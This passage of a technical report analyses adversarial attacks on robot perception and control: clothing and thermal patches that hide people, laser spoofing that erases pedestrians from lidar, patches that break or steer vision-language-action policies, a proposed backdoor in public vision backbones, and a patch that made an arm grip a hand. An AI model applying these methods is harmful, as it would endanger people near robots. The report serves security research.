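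Yan and colleagues report the strongest digital transfer. Their patch simultaneously lowers the person score, the accuracy of the box, and the chance that a good box survives the filter for overlapping boxes. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, average precision stayed below 45% for every pairing of eight detectors. Their physical trials do not separate familiar from unfamiliar detectors. Bagley and colleagues' experience is a reason not to assume the digital result would carry over.

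### From missed frames to lost tracks

Huang and colleagues also tested their pattern on four trackers in simulated video. Two of them, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, build tracks from a detector's output. The pattern increased DeepSORT's longest gap from 10 frames to 74, and ByteTrack's from 8 to 47. At 25 frames per second, 74 frames last almost three seconds, in which a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s would cover 4.4 m. That is nearly the whole distance to the point where the two paths cross in the earlier replanning example.

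The pattern had little effect on the other two trackers. QDTrack, which also compares the appearance of objects between frames, had a longest gap of 13 frames with and without the pattern. SiamRPN++ follows an image of its target without running a detector, and its longest gap rose from 6 frames to 8. However, a tracker of that kind needs another system to identify the person first. It could keep tracking someone the robot has already seen, but would not help with someone who comes into view wearing the pattern.

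Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines several cameras and moments in time, did worse. On a small set of driving scenes, it failed in 36.01% of cases without a pattern and in 65.84% with the new one. With the 2020 T-shirt pattern, which its designers did not optimise over sequences, it failed in 64.61% of cases in the same test. Optimising the pattern over sequences therefore seems to explain little of the attack's success against this detector.

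These studies also involve a different kind of attacker than an attack on a robot would. Bagley and colleagues assume that the attacker wears the patch, and Huang and colleagues write about surveillance cameras. In both settings, the wearer wants to go undetected. Near a robot, the wearer is the person who gets hurt, so an attacker who wants to harm someone else would have to get that person to put on the clothing. This is possible with supplied workwear but much harder than wearing it oneself.

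### Thermal cameras

Himmelsbach and colleagues relied on a thermal camera to tell people from transport vehicles around a robot arm. A thermal camera records the heat a surface gives off, so printed colours have no direct effect on it, and attackers have to change how warm the body appears. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces earlier attempts from small light bulbs to insulating clothing. Its patch combines areas at normal skin temperature with areas of low emissivity, which give off less heat and so look colder than they are.

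They filmed one person at a time at 2 to 8 m, facing the camera and turned 45° to either side. Without the patch, the YOLOv5 detector found 98.7% of the targets. Indoors, the patch succeeded 94.45% of the time, falling from 98.2% at 2 m to 90.1% at 8 m. Outdoors, the background affected success far more than distance did. The patch succeeded 82.42% of the time in front of vegetation and 52.78% in front of buildings.

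The team then optimised separate patterns for the two backgrounds. These reached 91.18% in front of vegetation and 80.43% in front of buildings, but the vegetation pattern reached only 31.03% in front of buildings. Someone walking from a park into a street would therefore need the pattern to change. Chen and colleagues built a switchable prototype with half as many cells as the fixed patch. With the matching patterns, it reached 82.35% in front of vegetation and 56.25% in front of buildings, so it could adapt to changing scenes but was less effective in each.

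As with clothing, size affected the result. Enlarging the patch by a little over half raised its digital success rate from 46.77% to 89.43%. The choice of detector also mattered. On digital images, the patch succeeded in 81.18% of cases on YOLOv5, 49.54% on DETR and 23.95% on YOLOv8. The newer YOLO and the urban background are both closer to a current delivery robot's conditions than the indoor trials that produced the 94.45% figure.

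### Removing a person from lidar data

Lidar attacks can work before any detector runs. A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the echo, and the distance follows from

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time until the echo returns. An object 3 m away sends the pulse back after 20 billionths of a second. The sensor cannot easily tell its own echo from someone else's pulse that arrives at the right moment, so an attacker with a laser can corrupt the measurement.

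In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) used a laser to delete people from lidar data. The laser made the sensor register strong echoes immediately in front of its housing. By default, the sensor keeps only the strongest echo in each direction, so it dropped the fainter one from the person. The sensor and the driving software then discarded the false echoes too, because points that close usually come from rain or the vehicle itself. That part of the scene then looked empty.

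This loss is more serious than the one a camera patch causes, because the person also disappears from any map built from the lidar's raw geometry, unless another sensor supplies the missing shape. The victim need not wear anything, since the attacker can stand at the roadside.

In the paper's best-known result, the attack removed at least 90% of a target's points 92.7% of the time as a car drove towards the target at about 5 km/h from 5 m away. For safety, the target was a traffic cone rather than a person. The team used a real pedestrian when it mounted the lidar on a robot vacuum cleaner moving at 0.1 m/s, and the rate was 95.9%. The attack removed every point 83.6% of the time from the car and 85.4% from the robot. In another test, a pedestrian walking past 4 m in front of a stationary car vanished completely while inside the attacked area. The team tested the laser at up to 10 m from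 the sensor, and it became less effective with distance and in daylight.

The attack can hide pedestrians from a detector without removing all their lidar points. Cao and colleagues simulated it on recorded driving data with 100 pedestrians, widening the affected part of the view one degree at a time. Erasing the pedestrians entirely took 8°, but the confidence of PointPillars, a lidar detector, fell below its detection threshold at 2°, and that of the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving system did so at 3°.

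Adding a camera did not help much, even though the simulated attack left the camera images untouched. Three models that combine the two sensors found 73%, 80% and 63% of the pedestrians before the attack. At 4°, each found 4%. The reason is clearest in Autoware's model, which accepts an obstacle only if the camera and lidar detections overlap by at least half. With no lidar detection to match, the software discarded the camera's correct one. A rule like this reduces false alarms, but it lets an attacker hide a person by blinding either sensor. Accepting a detection from either sensor would keep the person from being discarded, but the robot would stop more often for things that are not there.

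### What newer lidars changed

Cao and colleagues attacked the Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar that fires its pulses in a fixed, publicly documented pattern. Many newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that manufacturers introduced these features to keep lidars from interfering with one another. The features also make it difficult to place false points precisely. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that injects chosen shapes into a robot's lidar data. The attack requires knowing the scan pattern in advance, and the paper predicts that it will be less effective on these newer sensors.

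*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes a removal attack that floods the lidar with high-frequency pulses without synchronising them to the sensor. Some of these pulses arrive in nearly every measurement and drown out the real echo. *Neural Reconstruction* describes the outcome as close to random noise. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (October 2026), which presents a chip design, assumes that adapted versions of this attack still work against lidars with timing signatures. It gives erasing a pedestrian as an example of the attacker's goal.

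Newer lidars thus make it harder to remove points cleanly, but real data can still be lost. A robot may interpret an empty sector as free floor, and a sector full of random points as clutter or a broken sensor, either of which might make it stop. If its software filters out isolated points, however, it could turn the noise back into empty space.

Timing features also do not protect against an attack that redirects the lidar's own beam. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which is not specific to people, uses mirrors to make objects disappear from lidar data or to add false ones.

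### Why almost everyone hides people and hardly anyone relabels them

Eight of the studies above, including the 2019 patch and the 2020 T-shirt, give success figures for attacks on person detection. All eight tried to hide the person rather than make the model report a particular object, such as a box. Work on driving systems, described below, has however made models misidentify pedestrians as stop signs.

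One reason these studies hide people more often than they relabel them is that most concern surveillance, where someone who wants to avoid notice gains nothing from being labeled a suitcase. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also found that hiding is easier than relabeling. The lidar attack can only hide people, because deleting points cannot relabel what remains in the scene.

A relabelling attack on clothing may also be harder to sustain than a hiding attack. According to Huang and colleagues, steering a detector towards a particular wrong answer depends on fine detail in the pattern, which folds and movement disturb. They compared their design, which suppresses the signs of a person, with the earlier AdvReal, which draws the detector's attention to the pattern. When they blended the seams between repeated tiles of each pattern, AdvReal lost its effect and their own design kept working. This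 is only indirect evidence about relabelling, because neither design aims for a named class.

The scoring in these studies makes it hard to know how often attacks relabel people by accident. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector gives the wrong class, if its confidence is 0.5 or lower, or if its box overlaps the person too little. They mention that the detector classified the wearer as something other than a person in several samples, but don't say how many. Zhou and colleagues count low confidence and poor overlap together. Yan and colleagues use average precision for the class "person", which falls in the same way whether the detector misses the person or labels them as a bench.

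The published results make it possible to partly separate missed people from badly placed boxes. On YOLOv2, Huang and colleagues' success rate was 89.71% whether they required a box to overlap the person by 10% or by 50%, so few of those failures can be boxes in a slightly wrong place. For Zhou and colleagues, raising the required overlap from 1% to 50% increased digital success from 87.3% to 96.3%, so in about 9% of frames the detector still reported a person but located them badly. The overlap threshold can greatly affect the success rate. When Huang and colleagues required 90% overlap, even the plain white pattern counted as a success in 98.86% of images.

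No similar comparison separates people the detector misses from people it relabels. Judging how a robot would respond to a relabelled person requires knowing which label replaces "person", whether that label persists as the robot approaches, and whether the box stays on the body. These teams could determine the replacement label and the box's position from their existing recordings if they listed every box left on the wearer instead of only checking for a correct one. Testing whether the label persists requires new trials in which the camera moves towards the person at a robot's height and speed.

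## Attacks on shared vision backbones and the robot policies built on them

Each pattern in the camera tests above attacked one detector's scores, and many worked poorly on other detectors. An attacker can also target the vision backbone that supplies a detector with its features. Most developers download a large public backbone rather than train one, then add their own final layers, so the same backbone can serve classification, segmentation and depth estimation, as Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues note in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025). A change to the image that disturbs the backbone's features could disrupt all of these applications at once, without the attacker needing to see the final layers.

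If a robot's learned depth model uses the same backbone, one disturbance could corrupt both a person's label and the unlabelled shape that would otherwise remain on the robot's map. A depth camera or lidar that measures distance directly does not depend on the backbone.

### Attacking features instead of a class score

Let $f$ be the backbone and $h$ the final layers, often called the head. A hiding attack of the kind described so far lowers the score that the head gives to "person":

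$$\min_{\delta}\; s_{\text{person}}\big(h(f(x+\delta))\big)$$

A feature-space attack leaves out the head and pushes the features as far as possible from their normal values:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert$$

Both attacks limit the perturbation $\delta$ in the usual ways. The second needs only $f$, which anyone can download if it is public. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that such attacks also work on any model built on the backbone, even after developers fine-tune it for their own task.

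In exchange, the attacker gives up control over the result. Suppose the head computes a score $w \cdot z$ from the features $z$. A feature change $\Delta z$ alters that score by $w \cdot \Delta z$, which is zero when the change is perpendicular to $w$. Even a large change can therefore leave a particular head unaffected. If it does cause an error, the attacker hasn't chosen whether the robot misses a person, sees an obstacle that isn't there, stops, or fails in some other way.

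A targeted version restores that control. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a generator to alter each image until the backbone gives it the same features as a second image of the attacker's choice:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x_{\text{target}})\rVert$$

If the features match exactly, every head must give the same output for both images. With a person in $x$ and a stack of boxes in $x_{\text{target}}$, this would be a relabelling attack on every model that shares the backbone. The experiments covered ten methods of training backbones without labels, on three benchmark datasets, but did not test a moving robot. The generator also tailors the change to each image, which suits an attacker who can edit the camera's data but not one who uses a printed patch. On a robot, the attacker would want to change the features only where the person stands, because matching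 the whole image would also replace the rest of the scene.

A feature-space attack may also work on a backbone that differs from the attacker's copy, provided the two represent images in similar ways. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, compared the visual features of two VLA models and found that a linear map from one to the other explained about 65% of the variance. They then assume that the victim's features equal the attacker's features multiplied by a matrix $W$, plus a remainder. Subtracting the clean image's features from the patched image's gives

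$$\lVert \Delta z_{\text{victim}} \rVert \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert \Delta z_{\text{attacker}} \rVert - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any feature change, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the remainder can change. A large enough feature shift in the attacker's copy must therefore cause a shift in the victim's, unless $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is close to zero.

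There is little evidence that $W$ does not do this. Lu and colleagues show that the best-matched directions of the two feature spaces correlate almost perfectly, but the bound depends on the worst-matched one. The unexplained third of the variance could also make $\varepsilon$ large. The bound helps explain why an attack can transfer, but doesn't guarantee that one will, and it doesn't show whether the shifted features change the robot's movement.

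### A policy with no "person" label

VLA models make this last gap important. OpenVLA, an open model that many of the attacks below target, computes each action as

$$a = f_{\text{act}}\Big(f_{\text{lang}}\big(\big[\,f_{\text{proj}}(f_{\text{vis}}(x)),\; c\,\big]\big)\Big)$$

The vision part $f_{\text{vis}}$ combines features from two public backbones, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A projection layer converts these features into the input format of a language model, which processes them together with the instruction $c$. The final stage turns the result into a movement command of seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening.

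No stage produces a list of objects, a bounding box or a class label. The features may well contain information about a person in view, but the model never has to output it, so nobody can check whether an attack changed "person" to "box". Researchers can only observe that the robot moved differently. If an arm swings into someone, the policy might have lost track of the person, treated them as an object, or misjudged the gripper's position.

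### Making tasks fail

Six recent studies attacked working VLA models through their cameras. Lu and colleagues optimised a patch on one model and tested it on others. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did the same across three model designs. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used only the opening frames of a task to optimise each patch, because an attacker would rarely see the whole task in advance. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) placed its patch over the robot's gripper. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a patterned 3 cm-radius sphere called a Universal Adversarial Object.

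All six studies used manipulation tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and none describes a person in the scene. Five ran their simulations in LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, and Yang and colleagues used the RoboTwin simulator. The table gives one main result from each study, converted to the share of attempts that failed.

| Study | What the attacker used | Model and setting | Failures without attack | Failures with attack |
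|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lu and colleagues | Internals of a related model | OpenVLA-oft-w, simulated | 1.8% | 94.3% |
| Fu and colleagues | Internals of one model | Eleven other models, simulated | 12.7% | 61.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Some of the model's internals | OpenVLA, real arm, two tasks | 35% | 90% |
| Han and colleagues | The model's predicted actions | OpenVLA, simulated | 23.5% | 86.0% |
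| Tae and Lee | The model's internals | Pi0, simulated | 5.0% | 99.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's outputs | Pi0, simulated, tidy desk | 23% | 63% |

An earlier patch attack, presented in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, cut success rates on some simulated tasks by up to 100%. Most of the newer studies use versions of it as a baseline.

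The best physical evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who mounted a printed patch 18 cm across in view of an overhead camera and ran each task 50 times with it and 50 times without. The patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of attempts when they optimised the patch on the first 30 frames, and in 58.7% when they used only ten frames.

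Yang and colleagues report that the sphere reduced average task success by between 31.2% and 39.9%. Their results for the 13 individual tasks show that these figures are percentage points, so the relative losses are larger. On a tidy desk, Pi0's success rate fell from 77% to 37%, a loss of about half its successes. With clutter and changing light, it fell from 36% to 2%, which is a smaller drop in points but a loss of nearly all its successes. RDT, the other model they tested, followed the same pattern. On a real two-armed robot, average success over five tasks fell by 25.6 points for RDT and 31.8 for Pi0.

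Part of that loss may come from the sphere's presence rather than its pattern. Yang and colleagues compared scenes containing their sphere with scenes containing no sphere, and report no test with a plain sphere. A new object on the desk can be enough to make these models fail. When Han and colleagues put a harmless picture in OpenVLA's view, failures rose from 23.5% to 39.5%. With the optimised patch, failures reached 86.0%, so about a quarter of the total increase came from the mere presence of a patch.

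These figures do not measure danger to people. An arm that freezes and an arm that sweeps across the desk both count as failures, and the studies did not measure contact force or distance to a bystander. Some studies do describe the movement. In the frame after Wang and colleagues' patch appeared, the commanded direction usually differed from the normal one by 30° to 60°. If the arm held that heading for 20 cm, it would end up 10 to 20 cm from where it should be. In practice, the model issues a new command at every step and may correct the error or make it worse.

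### Corrupting the first step of a movement

The near-total failure rate in Tae and Lee's study depends on how Pi0 generates movements. Pi0 uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of movements in ten small steps:

$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \tfrac{1}{10}\, v(A_k, o), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 9$$

Here $A_k$ is the unfinished movement sequence and $o$ contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The learned function $v$ gives the direction in which to adjust the sequence. Tae and Lee optimised their patch to change $v$ as much as possible only at the first step. The other nine steps then start from a corrupted sequence and carry the error forward.

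The patch was weaker when it attacked several steps together than when it attacked only the first. Attacking the first step alone broke 99.8% of the tasks that Pi0 could otherwise do, compared with 77.5% for the first three steps together and 79.7% for the first five. The researchers traced this to conflicting gradients, the directions in which the optimiser changes the patch. A change that disturbs the first step tends to reduce the disturbance at the last ones, so adding the steps together cancels part of the effect.

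In the five attempts examined closely, the gripper closed after an average of 3.8 control steps, compared with 46 normally. The arm kept moving, and on average it ended 40.6 cm from its starting point and came no closer than 18.6 cm to the object it was supposed to pick up. The detector errors described earlier would not produce this behaviour, since the robot did not reach for the wrong object and nothing suggests that it mistook one object for another.

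Tae and Lee also tested an attack that targets only the visual features. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* to work without access to the policy's language model. It broke 25.3% of tasks on Pi0 but only 1.5% on its successor, Pi0.5. On Pi0.5, a patch of random noise of the same size broke 6.5%, and Tae and Lee's own patch broke 99.3%. These measurements come from a rival team, but they fit the argument about right angles above, because a policy can tolerate a disturbance of its features that does not point in a direction its later stages use.

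The comparison also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that a policy is robust. Tae and Lee cite a benchmark that had rated Pi0 as notably robust, and argue that earlier attacks failed because they were not designed around how the model generates movements. A developer who tests only weak or small patches could also judge a vulnerable policy fairly safe. Tae and Lee's attack broke at most 8.2% of tasks when changes to the patch were held to a low limit, but doubling the limit raised this to 97%. Patch size made a similar difference in Han and colleagues' tests. Their patch had only a modest effect when it covered 1% of the image, but it caused failure in 77% of attempts at 2% and 99% at 5%.

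### Transfer within and between model families

An attack on one VLA model often works on close relatives of that model, as would be expected if shared backbones made policies fail together. Lu and colleagues made a patch using OpenVLA, and it reduced the success rate of OpenVLA-oft-w, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, from 98.25% to 5.75%. The result supports the assumption that an attack can survive fine-tuning. In a test of which parts of the method mattered, the attacked model's success rate was 61.50% under the full attack and 85.75% when the feature-space terms were removed. Removing either the term that draws the model's attention to the patch or the term that detaches the patch's meaning from the instruction changed the success rate by at most two percentage points.

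Even among related models, the attack works better when the tasks match. Lu and colleagues also tested four models, each fine-tuned for a different LIBERO suite. They had made the patch on a model trained for the suite of long tasks, and task success on that suite fell to 3%. On the other three, it stayed between 43% and 66%. The weaker results that the paper labels "physical" come from patches optimised on a model trained with real camera recordings and then tested in the simulator, without a printed patch in front of a robot. Those patches left average task success at 40.25% and 61.50%.

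Fu and colleagues' average failure rate of 61.6% covers an even wider range of results. They optimised their patch on a version of OpenVLA and transferred it to eleven models. The three that were also versions of OpenVLA failed almost every time. The average failure rate was 74% for the four versions of UniVLA and 21% for the four versions of CronusVLA, which already failed 8% of the time without an attack. CronusVLA uses several recent frames instead of one, which might make it harder to mislead, but they did not test that explanation.

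Attacks seem to transfer even less well to the Pi0 family. Lu and colleagues report that their method improves attacks on Pi0 too, but Han and colleagues tested it on Pi0-FAST, a variant that generates movements differently, and found that the model failed 26.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for a harmless picture. Tae and Lee's patches transferred poorly even between two generations of the same model. A patch made for Pi0 caused failures in 8.9% of Pi0.5's tasks, and one made for Pi0.5 caused failures in 24.7% of Pi0's.

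An attacker who can query the target model does not need to transfer a patch from another model. Han and colleagues' black-box method sends the model altered images, reads the actions it predicts and adjusts the patch accordingly. Under this attack, Pi0-FAST failed in every attempt. The method makes about 200,000 queries per patch by default, which is feasible for someone with a copy of the model or unmonitored access to it, but not for someone who can only watch the robot work.

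So far, a shared backbone looks most dangerous when the attacker can obtain the same model or one fine-tuned from it. This is common because many robot policies start from a few public models. None of these six studies demonstrates the broader threat of one patch that disables every robot using DINOv2.

### Steering the robot to a chosen action

Most of these attacks only try to make the robot fail. Han and colleagues instead chose an action in advance, such as staying still or moving forward, and optimised the patch so that the policy would predict it. They tested a printed patch on a real Franka arm whose task was to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when the team removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. Nothing else changed, so the patch clearly caused the behaviour. The team tested only one task and didn't report the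 number of trials, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack works.

Their headline figures do not measure steering either. The 86.0% for OpenVLA counts every failed task, whether or not the robot performed the chosen action. A second measure, attack precision, fits the claim better:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T^{(i)}_{\text{target}}}{T^{(i)}}$$

The score is the fraction of steps in each attempt that matched the chosen action, averaged over all $N$ attempts. The team reports high precision.

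Making a robot repeat one action is also much easier than controlling what it achieves. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) explain that moving a bowl to the wrong place requires reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying and releasing in the right order, and each movement changes what the camera sees next. They also give a bound on how far a robot under attack can drift from the path the attacker wants. When errors tend to grow over time, a mistake early in the task adds more to this bound than a late one.

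Their attack changed the wording of the typed instruction, not the image. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task and failed the original one. The success rate still exceeded 90% on seven of the nine model designs they tested. The visual attacks in the table have not met such a strict standard. Attackers can also place written commands on signs in the robot's view, which this report covers with the tests of complete systems.

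The simpler kind of steering may be enough to cause harm near a person, though. If someone is standing in front of the arm, a patch that makes the arm move forward could cause contact without affecting how the policy represents the person. Freezing would usually be safer, except when the robot is already pressing on someone or has to move away from them.

### Changing how a policy represents a person

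None of the six studies includes people in its scenes, so none could show an attack on a backbone causing a working policy to represent a person as a static object. Two of them change how a policy represents something else, which gives an idea of what such an attack would involve.

Fu and colleagues attacked the policy's representation of the robot's arm. They argue that a VLA model must find the arm in the image before planning a movement from there to the target. Their patch weakens the features of the real arm and gives the patched area features that resemble an arm, so the policy plans from the wrong starting point. The attack largely stopped transferring when they left out the part that weakens the real arm. An unoptimised picture of an arm raised OpenVLA's failure rate on one suite from 16.0% to 66.2%, while random noise raised it to 26.8%.

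This is strong evidence that an attacker can interfere with the features of one thing in the scene. The method might work less well on people. A robot's arm appears in most of its training images and matters for every movement, so all of these policies have to learn to represent it. A policy trained on desk scenes without bystanders may have learned few features of people that affect its movements.

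Wang and colleagues' patch disrupts the link between the nouns in an instruction and the matching parts of the image. After the attack, the area that the model associated most strongly with "bowl" or "book" moved to the background or towards the patch. Wang and colleagues treat this shift as an indication of what the model is doing, not proof of why it fails. The method depends on the instruction naming the object. It could apply to a person in "hand the cup to the man", but an instruction would usually not mention someone who happens to be standing beside the desk.

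Since the policy has no label to inspect, a test would have to compare movements. Researchers could run the same task with a person beside the arm, with a box of similar size in the same place, and with the space empty. The policy would first have to treat the person differently without an attack, for example by slowing down or keeping a wider distance. If it then moved around the patched person as it does around the box, that would suggest the equivalent of relabelling, while moving as though the space were empty would suggest hiding. The test would also need a harmless patch as a control, given how much an ordinary picture disturbed OpenVLA.

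Researchers could also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from a policy's features whether a person is in view, and then check whether the attack changes the probe's output. A probe can show that information about the person has disappeared from the features or changed, but not that the policy was using that information, so the movement test would still be needed. Together, the two tests could distinguish an attack that changes how the policy represents a person from one like Tae and Lee's, which disrupts the movement itself.

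### Backdoored policies and backbones

Unlike the attacks in the table, a backdoor changes the model itself, but it has no effect until a chosen trigger comes into view. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues) planted backdoors in policies that use flow matching, like Pi0. According to Tae and Lee, the attack retrains the policy on poisoned data so that the trigger redirects the early steps of movement generation. It has to corrupt a wide range of those steps, whereas Tae and Lee's patch worked best against a single one. Their explanation is that a backdoor attack must train the model to respond in a new way, while a patch only has to exploit an existing weakness.

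*FlowHijack* alters the policy itself, so its backdoor affects only that policy and its copies. A backdoor in a public backbone could spread much further. An attacker could train the backbone to produce the features of a box for any image of a person with the trigger, then publish it. This would have the same effect as the targeted feature-space attack above, but without editing the robot's images. A developer who keeps the backbone fixed and trains only the final layers, as the iCub team did, would leave the backdoor intact. Fine-tuning the whole model might weaken it, but the developer would have no particular reason to check for a backdoor, because the backbone would perform normally on images without the trigger.

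An attacker using a backdoor would also not need to get a victim to wear adversarial clothing, because the attacker chooses the trigger during training and could pick something people near the robot already wear.

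## A robot arm made to grip at a person's hand

None of the attacks on robot policies described so far had a person within the arm's reach. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) put a printed patch on a card that someone held out to an industrial arm, and recorded where the gripper closed. To their knowledge, this was the first attack on an object's reported position to cause an incident with a person on a real system. They report a success rate of 57.5% over 40 trials, but most of those successes were probably grips that missed the card. Only five trials clearly ended with the gripper on a hand.

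### How the arm takes a card

The arm was a UR10e, a six-jointed model that Universal Robots builds for work near people. An industrial company had developed the card-picking software as a demonstration for a 2019 industry conference. A visitor waves at a camera beside the arm to start it, then holds out a card. A second camera on the gripper films the card, and a YOLOv3 detector locates the card's centre. The arm follows the card until the detected centre has stayed in the same position for 2 seconds, then stops and closes the gripper.

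The detector had only one class, "card", so the attack had no human label to remove. The software would have gripped at anything the detector located as a card. This was a mislocation attack, in which the software locates the card where the hand is. It is not evidence that an attacker could make a robot that recognises people misclassify a person as an object.

The two-second rule made the attack harder because the false position had to stay still for the full 2 seconds, as seen from a camera that moved with the arm, before the gripper would come down on a hand. If a patch only confused the detector, the reported position would jump around and the arm would keep following instead of gripping. But the software switched the detector off as soon as it decided to grip, so no later frame could correct the mistake.

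### Hiding the card and promoting the hand

In this white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's structure and parameters and how the software turns detections into commands. The attacker can also alter the cards but cannot change any program, because Jia and colleagues assume that integrity checks would catch such a change. They consider the access realistic because the computers that run the detector sit outside the arm's own controller, which is better protected.

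The patch goes on the object that the person hands over, so the attacker doesn't have to get the victim to wear anything, which was the difficulty with adversarial clothing. The patch is not camouflaged, and the team acknowledges that people would easily notice it.

The patch has to do two things at once: lower the detector's scores for the card and raise them for the hand. In simplified form, the team minimised

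$$\sum_{i}\left(S_{\text{card}}(i)+\frac{1}{S_{\text{hand}}(i)}\right)$$

over a set of photographs $i$. $S_{\text{card}}$ adds up the object and class scores in the part of the image that the detector takes for a card. $S_{\text{hand}}$ adds them up wherever the detector notices an object but doesn't think it is a card. Making the fraction smaller means making the hand's scores larger.

This only works if the detector detects the hand without the patch. In some images it did not, perhaps because the lighting or background was too similar to the hand, so the patch had no score to raise. Hiding the card also conflicted with moving the detection to the hand. The patch hid the card best when the team attacked both the object score and the class score for both the card and the hand, but it then did not always move the detection to the hand. It did so more reliably when it lowered only the card's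 object score and raised only the hand's class score.

The team called these patches targeted. It also made untargeted patches, which only had to make the detector report a wrong position.

### Five trials out of twenty

The team optimised its patches on 50 photographs of hand-held cards and tested them on 30 others taken under the same conditions, then on the arm. The fooling rate is the share of attacks that made the detector report a wrong position. The team didn't report this rate separately for untargeted patches on the arm, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

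| Test | Patch | Trials | Reported successes | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Photographs | Untargeted | 30 | 30 (100%) | 100% |
| Photographs | Targeted | 30 | 7 (23.33%) | 100% |
| Real arm | Untargeted | 20 | 18 (90%) | 90% (calculated) |
| Real arm | Targeted | 20 | 5 (25%) | 100% |
| Real arm | Both | 40 | 23 (57.5%) | 95% |

The fooling rate on photographs is a very weak measure, because any shift in the card's reported centre counted as fooling the detector. The smallest shift was half a pixel in an image 2,000 pixels wide, which would make no difference to a gripper. Untargeted patches shifted the centre by 445 pixels on average, but that average includes images in which the detector found no card and returned the corner of the image as the card's position.

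For the arm, the paper states a much stricter criterion, that an attack succeeds if the robot hits a person's hand while gripping. The totals are hard to reconcile with this. A fooling rate of 95% means the detector was fooled in 38 of the 40 trials. These include all 20 targeted trials, so the other 18 were untargeted, which matches the number reported as successes. Under the stated criterion, the robot would have hit the hand every time an untargeted patch fooled the detector, but in only 5 of the 20 trials with patches aimed at the hand.

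That is possible, since a gripper that misses a hand-held card may land on the fingers by accident. It seems more likely that "success" for the untargeted patches meant any wrong position, as it did with the photographs. A few of those 18 trials may not have ended in a grip. Jia and colleagues mention that the arm sometimes failed to take the card even when the detector drew the right box, because the predictions were too unstable and arrived too late to produce a command.

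The figure to use is therefore 5 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%.

The paper also doesn't report how often the arm gripped a hand when the card had no patch, or a harmless one. The person's fingers were already next to the target, so the arm could have gripped a hand even without the patch. If it had done so once in 20 trials with plain cards, a difference as large as five against one would still arise by chance about 18% of the time, even if the patch had no effect. The recordings partly make up for the missing comparison. The team checked the detector's output frame by frame, and one published image shows that output when the gripper closed on a hand. The study is good evidence that a patch can make the arm grip a hand, but it doesn't reliably show how often this would happen.

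### How much harm the grip could do

Jia and colleagues did not measure the force or pressure on the hand, and they report no injuries. The UR10e has 14 built-in safety functions, including an emergency stop, limits on the position and speed of its joints, and power and force limiting. The team relied on these functions when testing with people. It wrote that the functions protect against severe harm, but argued that they are "insufficient for deliberate attacks".

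The trials support only part of that argument. The safety functions didn't keep the gripper off the hand, but power and force limiting allows contact. Showing that power and force limiting fails against an attacker would require a measured contact force above the limit. The attacker in this study can change where the arm goes but not the program that caps its force.

The gripper may be less well protected than the arm, because the team added it and the functions that the paper names mostly concern the arm's joints and movement. The paper doesn't give the gripper's closing force or explain what limits it. A card weighs only a few grams, so the gripper could hold it with almost no force. The 10 kg metal part in the earlier calculation needs a far stronger grip, and the same mistake in that job could crush a finger.

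### Would a hand filter have stopped it?

The team concedes that the attack might work less well against a filter that detects hands, but adds that such a filter only helps where robots work with hands. Every handover involves hands, so the concession is considerable. *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (Li, Beuran and Chong, 2025) reports that many handover systems already locate the hand or estimate its pose, though mostly with a single object in view.

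How much a filter helps depends on what it blocks. In the doctoral thesis *Safe AI-Powered Visual Grasping for Human-Robot Interaction*, Li (2026) tested several filters on a real arm controlled by a grasp network. Such a network scores each point in the image for how well a gripper could hold something there, without identifying the object, and the arm goes to the point with the highest score. A hand can score well because it has a graspable shape.

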